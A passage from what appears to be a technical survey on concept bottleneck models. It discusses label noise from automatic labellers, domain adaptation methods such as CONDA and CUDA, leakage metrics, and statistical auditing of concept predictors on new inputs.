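Different weights can give the same scores when activations are redundant. If two units always respond identically to stripes, one classifier can use only the first and another only the second. Both detect stripes equally well, but their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. The reference directions also came from a different training method, which may have favoured different weights.

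A reference direction may not be the concept's true direction either. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that a linear classifier's weights also subtract unrelated signals. For example, if the first activation is the concept plus noise *n*, and the second is *n*/10, then the first minus ten times the second gives the concept exactly, so the best weights are (1, −10). Adding the concept to an image changes only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the weights and the concept's direction is about 0.10, even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

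This hardly matters for a concept score, but TCAV depends on the concept's own direction. Pahde and colleagues instead estimate that direction by subtracting the mean activations of images without the concept from the mean activations of images with it. In three controlled data sets, the resulting vectors were closer to the true direction than ordinary CAVs in every layer tested, although they separated the two groups of images less well.

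Random label noise shortens this difference between the means but does not change its direction, whereas systematic errors do. With the automatic labels, the four boat images give a difference of 1 for water and 0 for the hull, so the vector points towards water.

### From geometric shapes to birds

The labellers probably perform better on photographs than their results on Elements suggest. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to the difference between shapes on a white background and the natural images it was trained on. The labellers in the 2025 comparison also did badly on the artificial scenes of Shapes3D. In another respect, Elements is easier than photographs, because its program can combine colours and shapes freely. In photographs, boats usually appear with water and webbed feet with ducks, so a labeller has more opportunities to confuse one property with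 another.

On the CUB bird dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured only the error correlations, for the first 50 concepts. The labelling errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had many statistically significant correlations with the activations of an ordinary image network. When the researchers instead flipped 40% of the human labels at random, they found about as many significant correlations as chance would produce.

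The labellers' errors on real birds are therefore systematic, but it is unclear how much they distort the concepts. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, such as a black crown recorded for a female Wilson's warbler. These mistakes can also correlate with the activations.

### Remedies

A second labeller helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first confuses boats with water and the second is right about all four images. Averaging their labels halves the error, but the predictor still gives equal weight to water and hulls. Their disagreements are more useful, because they occur on exactly the two images that an expert should check. With three labellers whose errors fall on different images, a majority vote removes the errors. But if two of them confuse boats with water, the majority vote keeps that error.

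Labellers trained on similar photographs may well make similar errors, so a developer should compare their errors on the gold set before relying on a vote among them. Few studies seem to have tested this approach directly for concept predictors.

The developer can target a known mistake by correcting the prompt, for example by asking, "Is a boat visible, on water or on land? Water alone does not count." Another correction is to remove the class name from the prompt. Average gains like those De Santis and colleagues measured do not show that a particular confusion has gone. To check that, the developer needs to test both the labeller and the retrained predictor on gold examples of boats without water and water without boats.

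**Noise-robust training** has more experimental support, mostly for random errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that compares each label with a value drawn from the predictor's own probabilities. If the two match, the label causes no update. Suppose the predictor gives "boat" a probability of 80% and the label is wrongly "absent". Cross-entropy produces an update of size 0.8. The new loss produces that update only when the drawn value differs from the label, which happens in 80% of draws, so the average update is 0.64.

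Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise moves the gradient of this loss less than it moves the gradient of cross-entropy. This provides only limited support, because correct labels lose influence too. In the same example, the average update from a correct label falls from 0.2 to 0.04, a much larger reduction.

Their experiments are more convincing. In one, they flipped CUB labels with a probability between 10% and 40%, depending on how unsure the original annotator had been. A CBM trained with cross-entropy reached a concept AUC of 0.876 and a species accuracy of 73.3%. The new loss raised these to 0.913 and 79.3%. It also produced most of this gain in species accuracy without added noise, raising accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. The gain in concept AUC was more than twice as large with the noise as without it.

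Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that finds weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. With 20% of the CUB labels flipped, it raised concept accuracy from 91.6% to 92.5% and species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. With 40% flipped, species accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. Two other standard remedies, label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy, did worse than ordinary training with 20% of labels flipped, giving concept accuracies below 87%.

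With 20% noise and ordinary training, having a person correct the ten concepts per image about which the model was least certain raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%. Correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised it only to 62.1%. But choosing concepts by uncertainty depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. The boat predictor is completely certain that empty water shows a boat, so nobody would be asked to check that prediction.

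A robust loss cannot fix the boat predictor either, because its automatic labels are perfectly consistent with the concept "water". Correcting it requires images of boats on land and of water without boats. Where these are rare, an expert should search for them instead of labelling a random sample.

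## When the unlabelled inputs differ from the labelled data

A concept predictor trained on perfect labels can still fail on inputs that look different from its training data. Suppose it learned "yellow belly" from sharp photographs taken in daylight and is then applied to images from cameras in a nature reserve, which show the same species at dusk, from below and partly hidden by leaves. "Yellow belly" means the same in both sets of images, but the network's activations may differ so much that the learned boundary between "present" and "absent" is in the wrong place for the new images.

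Statisticians call this a covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes, while P(c | x), the probability that an input *x* shows the concept *c*, stays the same. A change of background can be enough to make concept models less accurate. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they identified about 80% of CUB birds in photographs like their training data, but only about 66% when the backgrounds changed.

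### Low-level and concept-level shifts

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, classify shifts by their effect on the concepts. A **low-level shift**, such as blur or noise, changes the image but not the concepts it shows. The distribution of concept scores should therefore stay the same, and if it doesn't, the error is in the concept predictor.

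A **concept-level shift** changes how often concepts occur, or which ones occur together, while the mix of classes stays the same. The standard example is Waterbirds, a two-class data set. In the source photographs, every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land. In the target photographs, the backgrounds are swapped, so the "water" scores of waterbirds should fall. Misclassifications come from a final classifier that learned to recognise waterbirds by the water.

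Real shifts can combine the two. For example, the reserve's cameras may take darker pictures, and the birds in them may stand in reeds more often. Neither kind includes a change in what a concept means. If fraud analysts start to count every prepaid card payment as a "suspicious payment", identical payments can get different labels before and after the change, and unlabelled data cannot reveal this.

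### A limit on the target error

Nobody can measure the concept error on the target inputs without labels, but a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 limits how large it can be. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply it to concept predictors:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + Ω + λ.

Each error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and the true concept value. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the share of wrong answers. The terms on the right are:

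- **Source error** is the predictor's error on new inputs of the same kind as the source data. With automatic labels, a developer measures only the disagreement with the labeller and has to add the labeller's own error rate.
- **d** is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Any two predictors of the permitted kind, such as linear classifiers on the activations, disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2.
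- **Ω** allows for the limited number of inputs. It shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the predictor and the confidence required.
- **λ** is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single predictor of the permitted kind could achieve.

When the source photographs differ from the reserve's, two predictors can agree on almost every source photograph and still disagree on the reserve's. The source labels then can't be used to decide which predictor to trust.

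Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because, under covariate shift, the same true rule applies to both sets. But a linear classifier on frozen activations may be unable to express that rule. For example, a person may still see a yellow belly in a dim photograph when the network's activations for yellow and white bellies are nearly identical. Measuring λ would require concept labels for the target inputs, so a developer without them can only assume that λ is negligible.

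### Estimating the divergence without concept labels

The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled inputs:

1. Draw equal numbers of source and target inputs and compute the activations that the concept predictor uses.
2. Mark each input as "source" or "target".
3. Train a simple classifier, the domain discriminator, to tell the two apart.
4. Measure its error *e* on inputs left out of training, and compute d ≈ 2(1 − 2e).

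If the two sets are the same size, 1 − 2*e* is the share of target inputs that the discriminator marks as "target" minus the share of source inputs that it marks as "target". Doubling this difference puts it on the same scale as *d*. The divergence is 0 if the discriminator can only guess (an error of 0.5) and 2 if it is perfect.

Suppose a developer can choose between two sets of labelled photographs, and a predictor trained on either has a source error of 0.02:

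| Source data | e | d | Source error + ½ d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from a neighbouring reserve | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Birdwatchers' portraits | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.82 |

If we leave out Ω and λ, the predictor trained on the neighbouring reserve would be wrong on at most 12% of the target photographs. For the one trained on the portraits, the limit is 82%. That is almost useless as a guarantee, because tossing a coin would be wrong only 50% of the time, but the comparison still favours the neighbouring reserve.

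A predictor could stay below even a low limit and still miss every example of a rare concept, because the limit applies only to the average over all inputs.

The divergence estimate can be too high or too low. If 90% of the inputs come from the source data, a discriminator that always predicts "source" has an error of 0.10, and the formula gives 1.6 even if the two distributions are identical. A linear discriminator can make the estimate too low, because two linear predictors can disagree in patterns that no single flat boundary can separate.

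The divergence can also reflect differences unrelated to the concepts. If a payment model's inputs include the date, the discriminator can separate this month's payments from last month's perfectly. The divergence is then 2, although the concept "suspicious email" may be as easy to detect as before.

### The Elements experiment with correct labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, the data set of computer-generated shapes, to test the effect of shift, with correct concept labels throughout. The task was again to classify images of single objects with a frozen network. They trained concept predictors on four kinds of image and checked the scores with the oracle classifier, the fixed rule that cannot compensate for wrong concepts.

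| Images used to train the concept predictor | Concept accuracy on the same kind of image | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| Visually distant images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 21% |

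The predictor in the last row is 98% accurate on images like its training data, so a developer who tested it only on such images would see no reason for concern. Its 77% accuracy on the task is probably little better than always answering "absent". As with the automatic labels, task accuracy did not reveal the problem when a trained classifier was used, because it was 100% in all four cases.

The predictor trained on several objects that all share the concept is a milder case. Its concept accuracy was only 70%, but the oracle classifier was almost always right. The shift probably moved the scores past the threshold without changing which colour, shape and texture scored highest. The directions it learned support this explanation, since their average cosine similarity to directions trained on the task's own images was 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the predictor trained on distant images. A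 few gold labels from the target inputs could correct a misplaced threshold, but they could not correct a wrong direction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then estimated the divergence for every pairing of the four image sets and compared it with the change in concept error from source to target. The correlation was above 0.9, and the distant images had both the highest divergences and the largest changes in error.

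This result is less general than it seems, because the published procedure takes each concept's positive examples from the source set and its negative examples from the target set. A predictor can separate these by recognising the data set instead of the concept, and will then predict "absent" for every target input. The divergence measures how easily the two sets can be told apart, so this error becomes more likely as the divergence increases. The correlation may be weaker when positive and negative examples come from the same collection, as they should where possible.

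The correlation was above 0.85 when real photographs in CUB were compared with those in Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, colours and textures. Two data sets allow only four pairings, including each set with itself, so a correlation this large could easily be due to chance if it was calculated from the four averages. The researchers also paired some concepts that didn't match exactly, such as "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden, so part of the error may come from a difference in meaning.

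The estimate is still useful for choosing between sets of labelled data because it takes little effort and needs no new concept labels, but it does not replace gold labels on the target inputs.

### CONDA: adapting a model already in use

If no similar labelled data exist, a developer can try to adapt the model with unlabelled target inputs. Choi and colleagues developed CONDA (concept-based dynamic adaptation) for CBMs built on a frozen foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP. CONDA needs only the mean and spread of the source concept scores for each class, not the source data.

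CONDA first predicts the class of each target image in two ways. CLIP compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", and a linear classifier trained on the source data makes a second prediction. CONDA uses the more confident prediction as a pseudo-label. It then goes through the target images in batches and makes three changes to the model.

**Concept-score alignment** moves the concept vectors so that target images get scores like those of source images of the same class. Let D_own be the distance from an image's concept scores to the source average for its guessed class, and D_other the mean distance to the averages of the other classes. Both distances take into account how much the scores normally vary. Training minimises the average of

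log(D_own / D_other)

plus a penalty, λ_move‖C − C_source‖², on how far the concept vectors *C* move from their original values. This step is meant for low-level shifts.

**Adjusting the classifier** means retraining the class weights on the pseudo-labels while keeping the concept vectors fixed, with a penalty that keeps most weights small. This is meant for concept-level shifts, in which the concepts are still detectable but relate differently to the classes.

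**Residual concepts** are a few new vectors for information that the original list lacks. Training adjusts them to improve the class predictions and discourages overlap with existing concepts. The vectors start unnamed, so an automatic method compares each vector's scores with CLIP's scores for candidate phrases and assigns the best-matching phrase as its name if the match is close enough.

The table shows the accuracy of a post-hoc CBM, averaged over the classes. The CIFAR images have added noise, blur and similar damage. Metashift contains cats and dogs in new surroundings, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from a different hospital.

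| Data set | CBM on source data | CBM on target data | With CONDA | CLIP-type model alone, on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 82.6% | 84.4% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 51.5% | 53.9% | 51.9% |
| Waterbirds | 97.8% | 32.0% | 60.7% | 61.1% |
| Metashift | 97.9% | 84.5% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 89.1% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 84.6% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large only because the unadapted model was less accurate than chance. CONDA raised the model's accuracy to about that of the CLIP pseudo-labels it learned from. When Choi and colleagues replaced these pseudo-labels with the true classes, accuracy reached 95.4%, so the main limit on accuracy was the quality of the pseudo-labels.

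Adapting a CBM with inaccurate pseudo-labels can make it less accurate. On Metashift images with heavy added noise, CLIP alone had an accuracy of about 70.5%, and the unadapted CBM had 89.0%. Aligning the scores and adjusting the classifier lowered the CBM's accuracy to 67.6%. CONDA also reduced the accuracy of another type of CBM on both CIFAR sets and on Camelyon17, where that model had been more accurate than the source of its pseudo-labels. A developer should therefore check a small sample of pseudo-labels before using them.

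The individual steps mostly worked as intended. Score alignment contributed most on damaged images and on slides from the other hospital. It did little on images with swapped backgrounds, where adjusting the classifier alone matched or beat the full procedure.

Choi and colleagues did not compare the adapted concept scores with gold labels, so their accuracy figures do not show whether the explanations improved. They examined the class weights instead and found that, after adaptation on Waterbirds, land-related concepts counted in favour of "waterbird". They regard this as a successful adjustment to the new data. The weights may well describe the adapted model accurately, but they also show that it still judges birds by their background. The residual concepts look more promising, because the original list contained no parts of birds and the automatic method named three of the five new concepts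 "feathers", "wings" and "beak".

### CUDA: training on both sets of inputs

Xu and colleagues' method, CUDA (concept-based unsupervised domain adaptation), instead trains a new model on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs together. The source data need both class and concept labels.

An encoder produces two vectors for each concept *i*, one for "present" and one for "absent", and combines them according to the predicted probability ĉ:

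vᵢ = ĉᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) vᵢ⁻.

A classifier predicts the class from these combined vectors, called concept embeddings, and a domain discriminator learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the encoder so that the discriminator does worse. The encoder must also keep the class and concept predictions accurate on the source data.

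The design follows from a bound that Xu and colleagues prove for tasks with two classes:

target class error ≤ source class error with true concepts + ½ d + η + R × source concept error.

Here *d* is the divergence between the target embeddings and source embeddings built from the true concepts, and η is the lowest total class error that one classifier could achieve on both. The last term measures how far the predicted source concepts are from the true ones. The constant *R* is larger when the classifier's output can change more abruptly and when the "present" and "absent" vectors are farther apart.

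The bound cannot be calculated without a value for *R*, but it shows which quantities training should reduce. It limits only the class error and does not include the concept error on the target inputs, which determines whether the explanations are right.

### Why exact alignment hurts

If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the source and target embeddings have the same distribution, and so do the predicted concepts. But a concept's true frequency may differ between the two sets. In an example from Xu and colleagues, mainly brown birds could make up 19% of the source data and 17% of the target data.

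A difference of two percentage points does little harm, but larger differences are common. Suppose 40% of the source birds have webbed feet and only 10% of the target birds do. If the predictor is right about every source bird, exact alignment forces it to predict webbed feet for 40% of the target birds too, so it is wrong about at least 30% of the target birds. In general, under exact alignment, the source and target error rates for a concept must add up to at least the difference in how common the concept is in the two datasets.

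CUDA therefore tolerates some difference. It replaces the discriminator's loss *L* in the encoder's training with

min(L, τ),

so the encoder gains nothing from raising the loss above the threshold τ. A discriminator that can only guess has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. With τ = 0.5, the encoder can stop well before that point and keep some of the difference between the two sets.

The published settings make it doubtful that this tolerance explains CUDA's results. In five of the nine experiments, τ was 0.7. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.7 is above the loss for pure guessing, so the threshold would hardly ever apply and the encoder would be aiming for almost exact alignment.

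### CUDA's results on concepts and classes

Xu and colleagues measured F1 for concepts and accuracy for classes on the target inputs, and each cell in the table lists them in that order. The bird experiments change the background. The digit experiments move from plain handwritten digits (MNIST) to coloured ones (MNIST-M) or to another handwritten set (USPS), and from photographed house numbers (SVHN) to MNIST.

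| Source → target | Ordinary CBM | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2 classes | 83.9% / 74.8% | 85.0% / 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 83.1% / 63.9% | 85.1% / 75.9% |
| CUB → Waterbirds | 82.1% / 63.9% | 82.8% / 74.7% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 72.9% / 49.7% | 97.2% / 95.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 79.5% / 65.0% | 91.0% / 82.5% |
| MNIST → USPS | 79.3% / 61.8% | 97.5% / 96.0% |

On the bird data, class accuracy rose by 11 to 18 points, but concept F1 rose by no more than two points. Better concept scores can hardly explain the gain in accuracy. As in other concept embedding models, the classifier uses more than the concept scores shown to the user, so much of the improvement probably comes from information the user cannot see.

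On the digits, concept and class predictions improved together. The 11 concepts were shapes such as "ring" and "corner". The digit largely determines these shapes, so a model that recognises the digit can predict them. The digits are therefore a weaker test than photographs in which each bird has its own attributes.

CUDA also raised class accuracy by about 2 to 6 points over an ordinary CBM when the source and target images showed skin conditions on different ranges of skin tone. The best adaptation method without concepts outperformed CUDA in both 200-species experiments, with almost 80% accuracy, but reached only 45.7% on the two-class version.

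Xu and colleagues also ran CONDA on the same data. It reached 70.2% accuracy on the two-class bird data but less than 1% on the 200-species data, where an unadapted post-hoc CBM reached 29.0%. CLIP alone identified only 1.9% of the birds in the 200-species data, so poor pseudo-labels probably explain CONDA's failure there. They do not explain its low accuracy on the skin images, which was at most 15% even though CLIP was about 70% accurate. The settings may have been unsuitable for those images, so that result is weak evidence against CONDA.

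### How a concept can lose its meaning

Adaptation can improve class predictions while making an explanation false. Suppose the network has one activation for water and one for land, each either 0 or 1, and the concept vector for "water" is (1, 0). In the source photographs, waterbirds have activations (1, 0) and landbirds have (0, 1), so waterbirds score 1 for "water" and landbirds score 0.

In the target photographs, the backgrounds are swapped, so waterbirds have the activations (0, 1) and a correct "water" score of 0. Score alignment, however, favours a vector that restores the source pattern, in which waterbirds score 1, and the vector (0, 1) does this perfectly. Every class prediction is right again, but the concept still called "water" now detects land. The explanation shown to a user for a duck in a meadow would therefore wrongly give water as the reason the model recognised it.

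Adjusting only the classifier avoids this. The "water" vector stays at (1, 0), and the weights change so that land counts in favour of "waterbird". The explanation may be unwelcome, but it accurately describes the adapted model.

The penalty on movement is meant to keep CONDA's vectors near their original meaning. Choi and colleagues found that with score alignment alone and a weak penalty, accuracy for the worse class on Waterbirds fell to almost zero. With all three steps active, the strength of the penalty made little difference to accuracy. But stable accuracy doesn't guarantee that the vectors kept their meaning, because the classifier can compensate for changes in them.

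CUDA has no such penalty. Its concept loss does fix what each concept means on the source data, but nothing fixes it on the target inputs. If half the birds in each set have a crest, the encoder could give crested target birds the embeddings of uncrested source birds, and vice versa. The two distributions would then match exactly, but every "crest" prediction on the target inputs would be wrong. A complete swap is unlikely when the encoder starts from a good pretrained network, but alignment could mismatch smaller groups in the same way.

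A developer who has gold labels for the source data can use them to detect some of these changes. If the adapted "water" vector no longer detects water in the source photographs, it probably no longer represents water. A small drop in performance on those photographs is less worrying after a low-level shift, since a vector adapted to dark images may do slightly worse on bright ones. The developer should keep the original vectors for comparison and inspect the target images on which the original and adapted vectors' scores differ most.

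## Checking that concepts are detected correctly on new inputs

Class labels are usually easier to get than concept labels, so developers often check a CBM by measuring its class accuracy. This is poor evidence that the concepts are detected correctly, because a classifier can be accurate even when the concept scores are meaningless. A reliable check requires people to look at some of the target inputs.

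### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

Suppose a network has two activations, *a₁* and *a₂*, and its score for "Wilson's warbler" is *a₁ − a₂*. A developer draws random weights to create two "concepts":

- "yellow belly" = a₁ + a₂
- "black crown" = a₁ − 2a₂

The two scores together determine both activations, although neither score has anything to do with bellies or crowns. A classifier can therefore recover the warbler score exactly by weighting "yellow belly" by 1/3 and "black crown" by 2/3. The user sees an accurate model with a plausible explanation, in which the crown matters twice as much as the belly.

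The same thing happens in networks with hundreds of activations. Let *d* be the number of activations, *k* the number of random concepts and *w* the weights of the original class score. Srivastava and colleagues proved that a linear classifier on the random concepts can approximate the class score with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. The limit falls steadily as *k* grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as activations.

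Fewer concepts are often enough because, as Schmalwasser and colleagues note, a network's activations tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the *d*-dimensional space around it. If the surface is flat and has *m* dimensions, *m* random concepts suffice to reconstruct the activations exactly. If it is curved, the number needed grows in proportion to *m* but only logarithmically with *d*, although the classifier may then have to be non-linear.

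They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a frozen CLIP image network, using random directions as concepts and training only the final classifier. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations from the scores more closely. CBMs with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random directions, whether the names came from Broden, GPT-3.5 or ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Results on CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements were similar.

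Task accuracy therefore means little without a control that uses meaningless concepts. This control is more informative for Tapli and colleagues' non-linear concept predictor than for a linear one. On their 100-class version of ImageNet, meaningless concepts lowered the non-linear predictor's accuracy by about 25 percentage points but hardly changed the linear predictor's. With meaningless concepts, the non-linear predictor was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

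### Limiting how many concepts a class can use

Reconstructing the activations takes many scores at once, so a limit on the number of concepts makes it harder. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0].

Here *C* is the number of classes, *Wᵢⱼ* is the weight of concept *j* for class *i*, and the bracketed term is 1 when that weight is not zero. If three classes use four, five and six concepts, the NEC is 5. To compare models fairly, the developer adjusts the sparsity penalty until every model has the same NEC.

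On CIFAR-100, again with a CLIP network, named concepts gave much higher accuracy than random directions when the NEC was limited to 5. Accuracy was 65.7% for VLG-CBM, 56.5% for label-free CBM and 29.5% for random directions. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, the accuracies were 66.5%, 62.2% and 47.2%, so random directions narrowed the gap as the limit increased.

A short explanation also reflects a model's decisions more accurately when the NEC is low. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49% of decisions changed for a label-free CBM without an NEC limit. For VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed, which is expected because it had few other weights to remove.

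But NEC measures only how many concepts are used, not what their scores respond to. De Santis and colleagues' CBM, whose concepts were phrases like "bird pizza", used only one or two concepts per prediction, so it would pass any reasonable limit on NEC.

### Measuring leakage

Debole and colleagues measure leakage more directly in their 2025 comparison of labellers. Their score, LEAK, relies on the fact that concepts unrelated to the class should be of little use for predicting it:

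1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their gold labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the class from the first ℓ gold labels, and another to predict it from the first ℓ predicted scores.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's to get gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to the total number of concepts, *k*.

The score is then

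LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where *Z* is 1 minus the average F1 with gold labels. Suppose a model has three concepts:

| Concepts used | F1 with gold labels | F1 with predicted scores | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.40. The average F1 with gold labels is 0.667, so *Z* is 0.333 and *kZ* is 1. LEAK is therefore 0.40, which means the predicted scores achieved 40% of their maximum possible gain over the gold labels.

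Other measures use mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, which is extra information about the class, from inter-concept leakage, which is extra information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced scores for both. In the version that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses, the task leakage of a concept with true value *c* and predicted score *ĉ* is

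max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where *y* is the class and *H(y)* its entropy. Suppose there are two equally common species and half the birds of each have a crest. A true crest label then provides no information about the species. If the "crest" score is always high for one species and low for the other, it provides one full bit, and the leakage is 1.

On a set of illustrated news articles, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* found more task leakage in poorly detected concepts than in the others. However, the paper used automatic labels as the "true" concepts, so "poorly detected" means that detection did not match the labeller's scores.

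Some of the extra information may be legitimate. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on CUB's per-photograph concept labels, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 58.2% for a CBM trained on the same labels. Part of the difference may be leakage, but a graded score can also describe a bird more precisely than a crowd worker's yes-or-no label.

### Concept quality and task accuracy

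Debole and colleagues also trained CBMs on the human and automatic labels. The task was to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, and to predict a person's gender in CelebA and the species in CUB. Each cell gives the task F1, the concept AUC and the LEAK score.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
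| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

On CUB, label-free CBM had a higher task F1 than VLG-CBM but much worse concepts. On CelebA, the model with human labels had the best concepts but tied for the lowest task F1. In both cases, a developer who chose by task F1 would have picked a model with worse concepts.

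Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so an average of 0.17 over 42 concepts would require a predictor that regularly ranks images without a concept above images with it. The reported values may be on some other scale, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the values themselves.

A low LEAK score does not show that concepts are correct either. Label-free CBM scored 0.01 on CUB, although its concepts were the worst in the CUB column. If the gold labels were the usual species-level ones, they identify the species so well that predicted concept scores could hardly improve on them, and LEAK would be close to zero for any model.

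### Swapping concept predictors

LEAK requires gold labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a test that requires only class labels. They train several CBMs independently on the same concept list, then connect one model's concept predictor to another's final classifier. If "black crown" means the same in both models, accuracy should hardly fall.

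On CUB with human concept labels, swapping lowered the accuracy of ordinary jointly trained CBMs by an average of 0.49 percentage points. When the researchers reduced the weight of the concept loss in training on computer-generated shapes, task accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but accuracy after swapping and agreement with the true concepts both fell to chance. Each pair had apparently learned an encoding that worked only within that pair.

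The swap test cannot detect an error that all the models share. If they all learned "boat" from labels that mark water, their predictors are interchangeable and wrong in the same way.

### Agreement with automatic labels

For the same reason, testing the predictor on held-out automatic labels is not enough. A high score shows only that the predictor imitates the labeller. Suppose the labeller is correct on 80% of the target inputs and the predictor agrees with it on 95% of all target inputs. The predictor's accuracy is 85% if the labeller is wrong on every input where they disagree, and 75% if the labeller is right on all of those. With perfect agreement, it would be exactly 80%, so closer imitation only limits how far the predictor's accuracy can differ from the labeller's.

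Balayan and colleagues' fraud model matched later rule-based labels well but matched the analysts' labels barely better than chance. A developer who tested it only against the rule-based labels would have given the analysts nearly useless explanations.

### Auditing the target inputs

The most dependable check is a gold audit like the one for a labeller, but on a random sample of target inputs. The expert should not see the predictions. If the predictor is right about a concept in 170 of 200 inputs, its estimated accuracy is 85%. The usual 95% margin of error is

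1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. The total number of target inputs hardly matters, so 200 labels are about as informative for a million photographs as for ten thousand.

The formula assumes that the 200 inputs are independent. Cameras in a nature reserve often take a burst of pictures of the same bird, and 200 frames from ten bursts are closer to ten independent observations than to 200. The developer should therefore draw bursts at random and check one frame from each. With 100 concepts, about five of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance, so the developer should check a single surprising result on a second sample.

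### Rare concepts

A concept present in 2% of inputs will appear about four times in a sample of 200. If the predictor finds three of the four, its estimated recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Accuracy is uninformative for a concept this rare, because a predictor that never detects it would still be correct on 98% of inputs.

The expert can find more positives by sampling according to the predictor's score. Suppose there are 20,000 target photographs and the predictor marks the 500 in the top band as "present":

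| Score band | Photographs | Checked | Concept present | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 100 | 4 | 80 |
| Low | 17,500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 60%, and the estimated recall is 300 out of 380, or 79%. Each band must be weighted by its size. Without weighting, the estimated share of photographs containing the concept would be 21% (64 positives in 300 checks) instead of 1.9%.

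The recall estimate is still uncertain because it depends heavily on the low band. If 1% of the photographs in that band show the concept, there are another 175 positives and recall is only 54%. A check of 100 photographs from the band would miss all of these positives 37% of the time. Most additional checks should therefore go to the low band.

### Combining a few gold labels with many automatic ones

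An audit uses only the inputs that an expert has seen, although the developer also has automatic labels for all the others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. Suppose we want to know how common a concept is in the target inputs. The estimate is

average automatic label on all inputs − average of (automatic − gold) on audited inputs.

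The second part measures the labeller's bias. If the labeller marks a concept as present in 30% of 20,000 photographs, and the audit shows that this overstates the concept's frequency by 5 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 25%.

The margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²_error / n + σ²_auto / N),

where *n* is the number of audited inputs, *N* the number of inputs with only automatic labels, σ²_error the variance of the labeller's errors and σ²_auto the variance of its labels. Suppose the 200 audited photographs contain 14 false positives and 4 false negatives. The bias is (14 − 4)/200 = 5 points, the error variance is about 0.088 and the margin is about 4.1 points. With the 200 gold labels alone, it would be 6.0 points. The automatic labels are worth about 220 extra gold labels in this example, even though they are biased.

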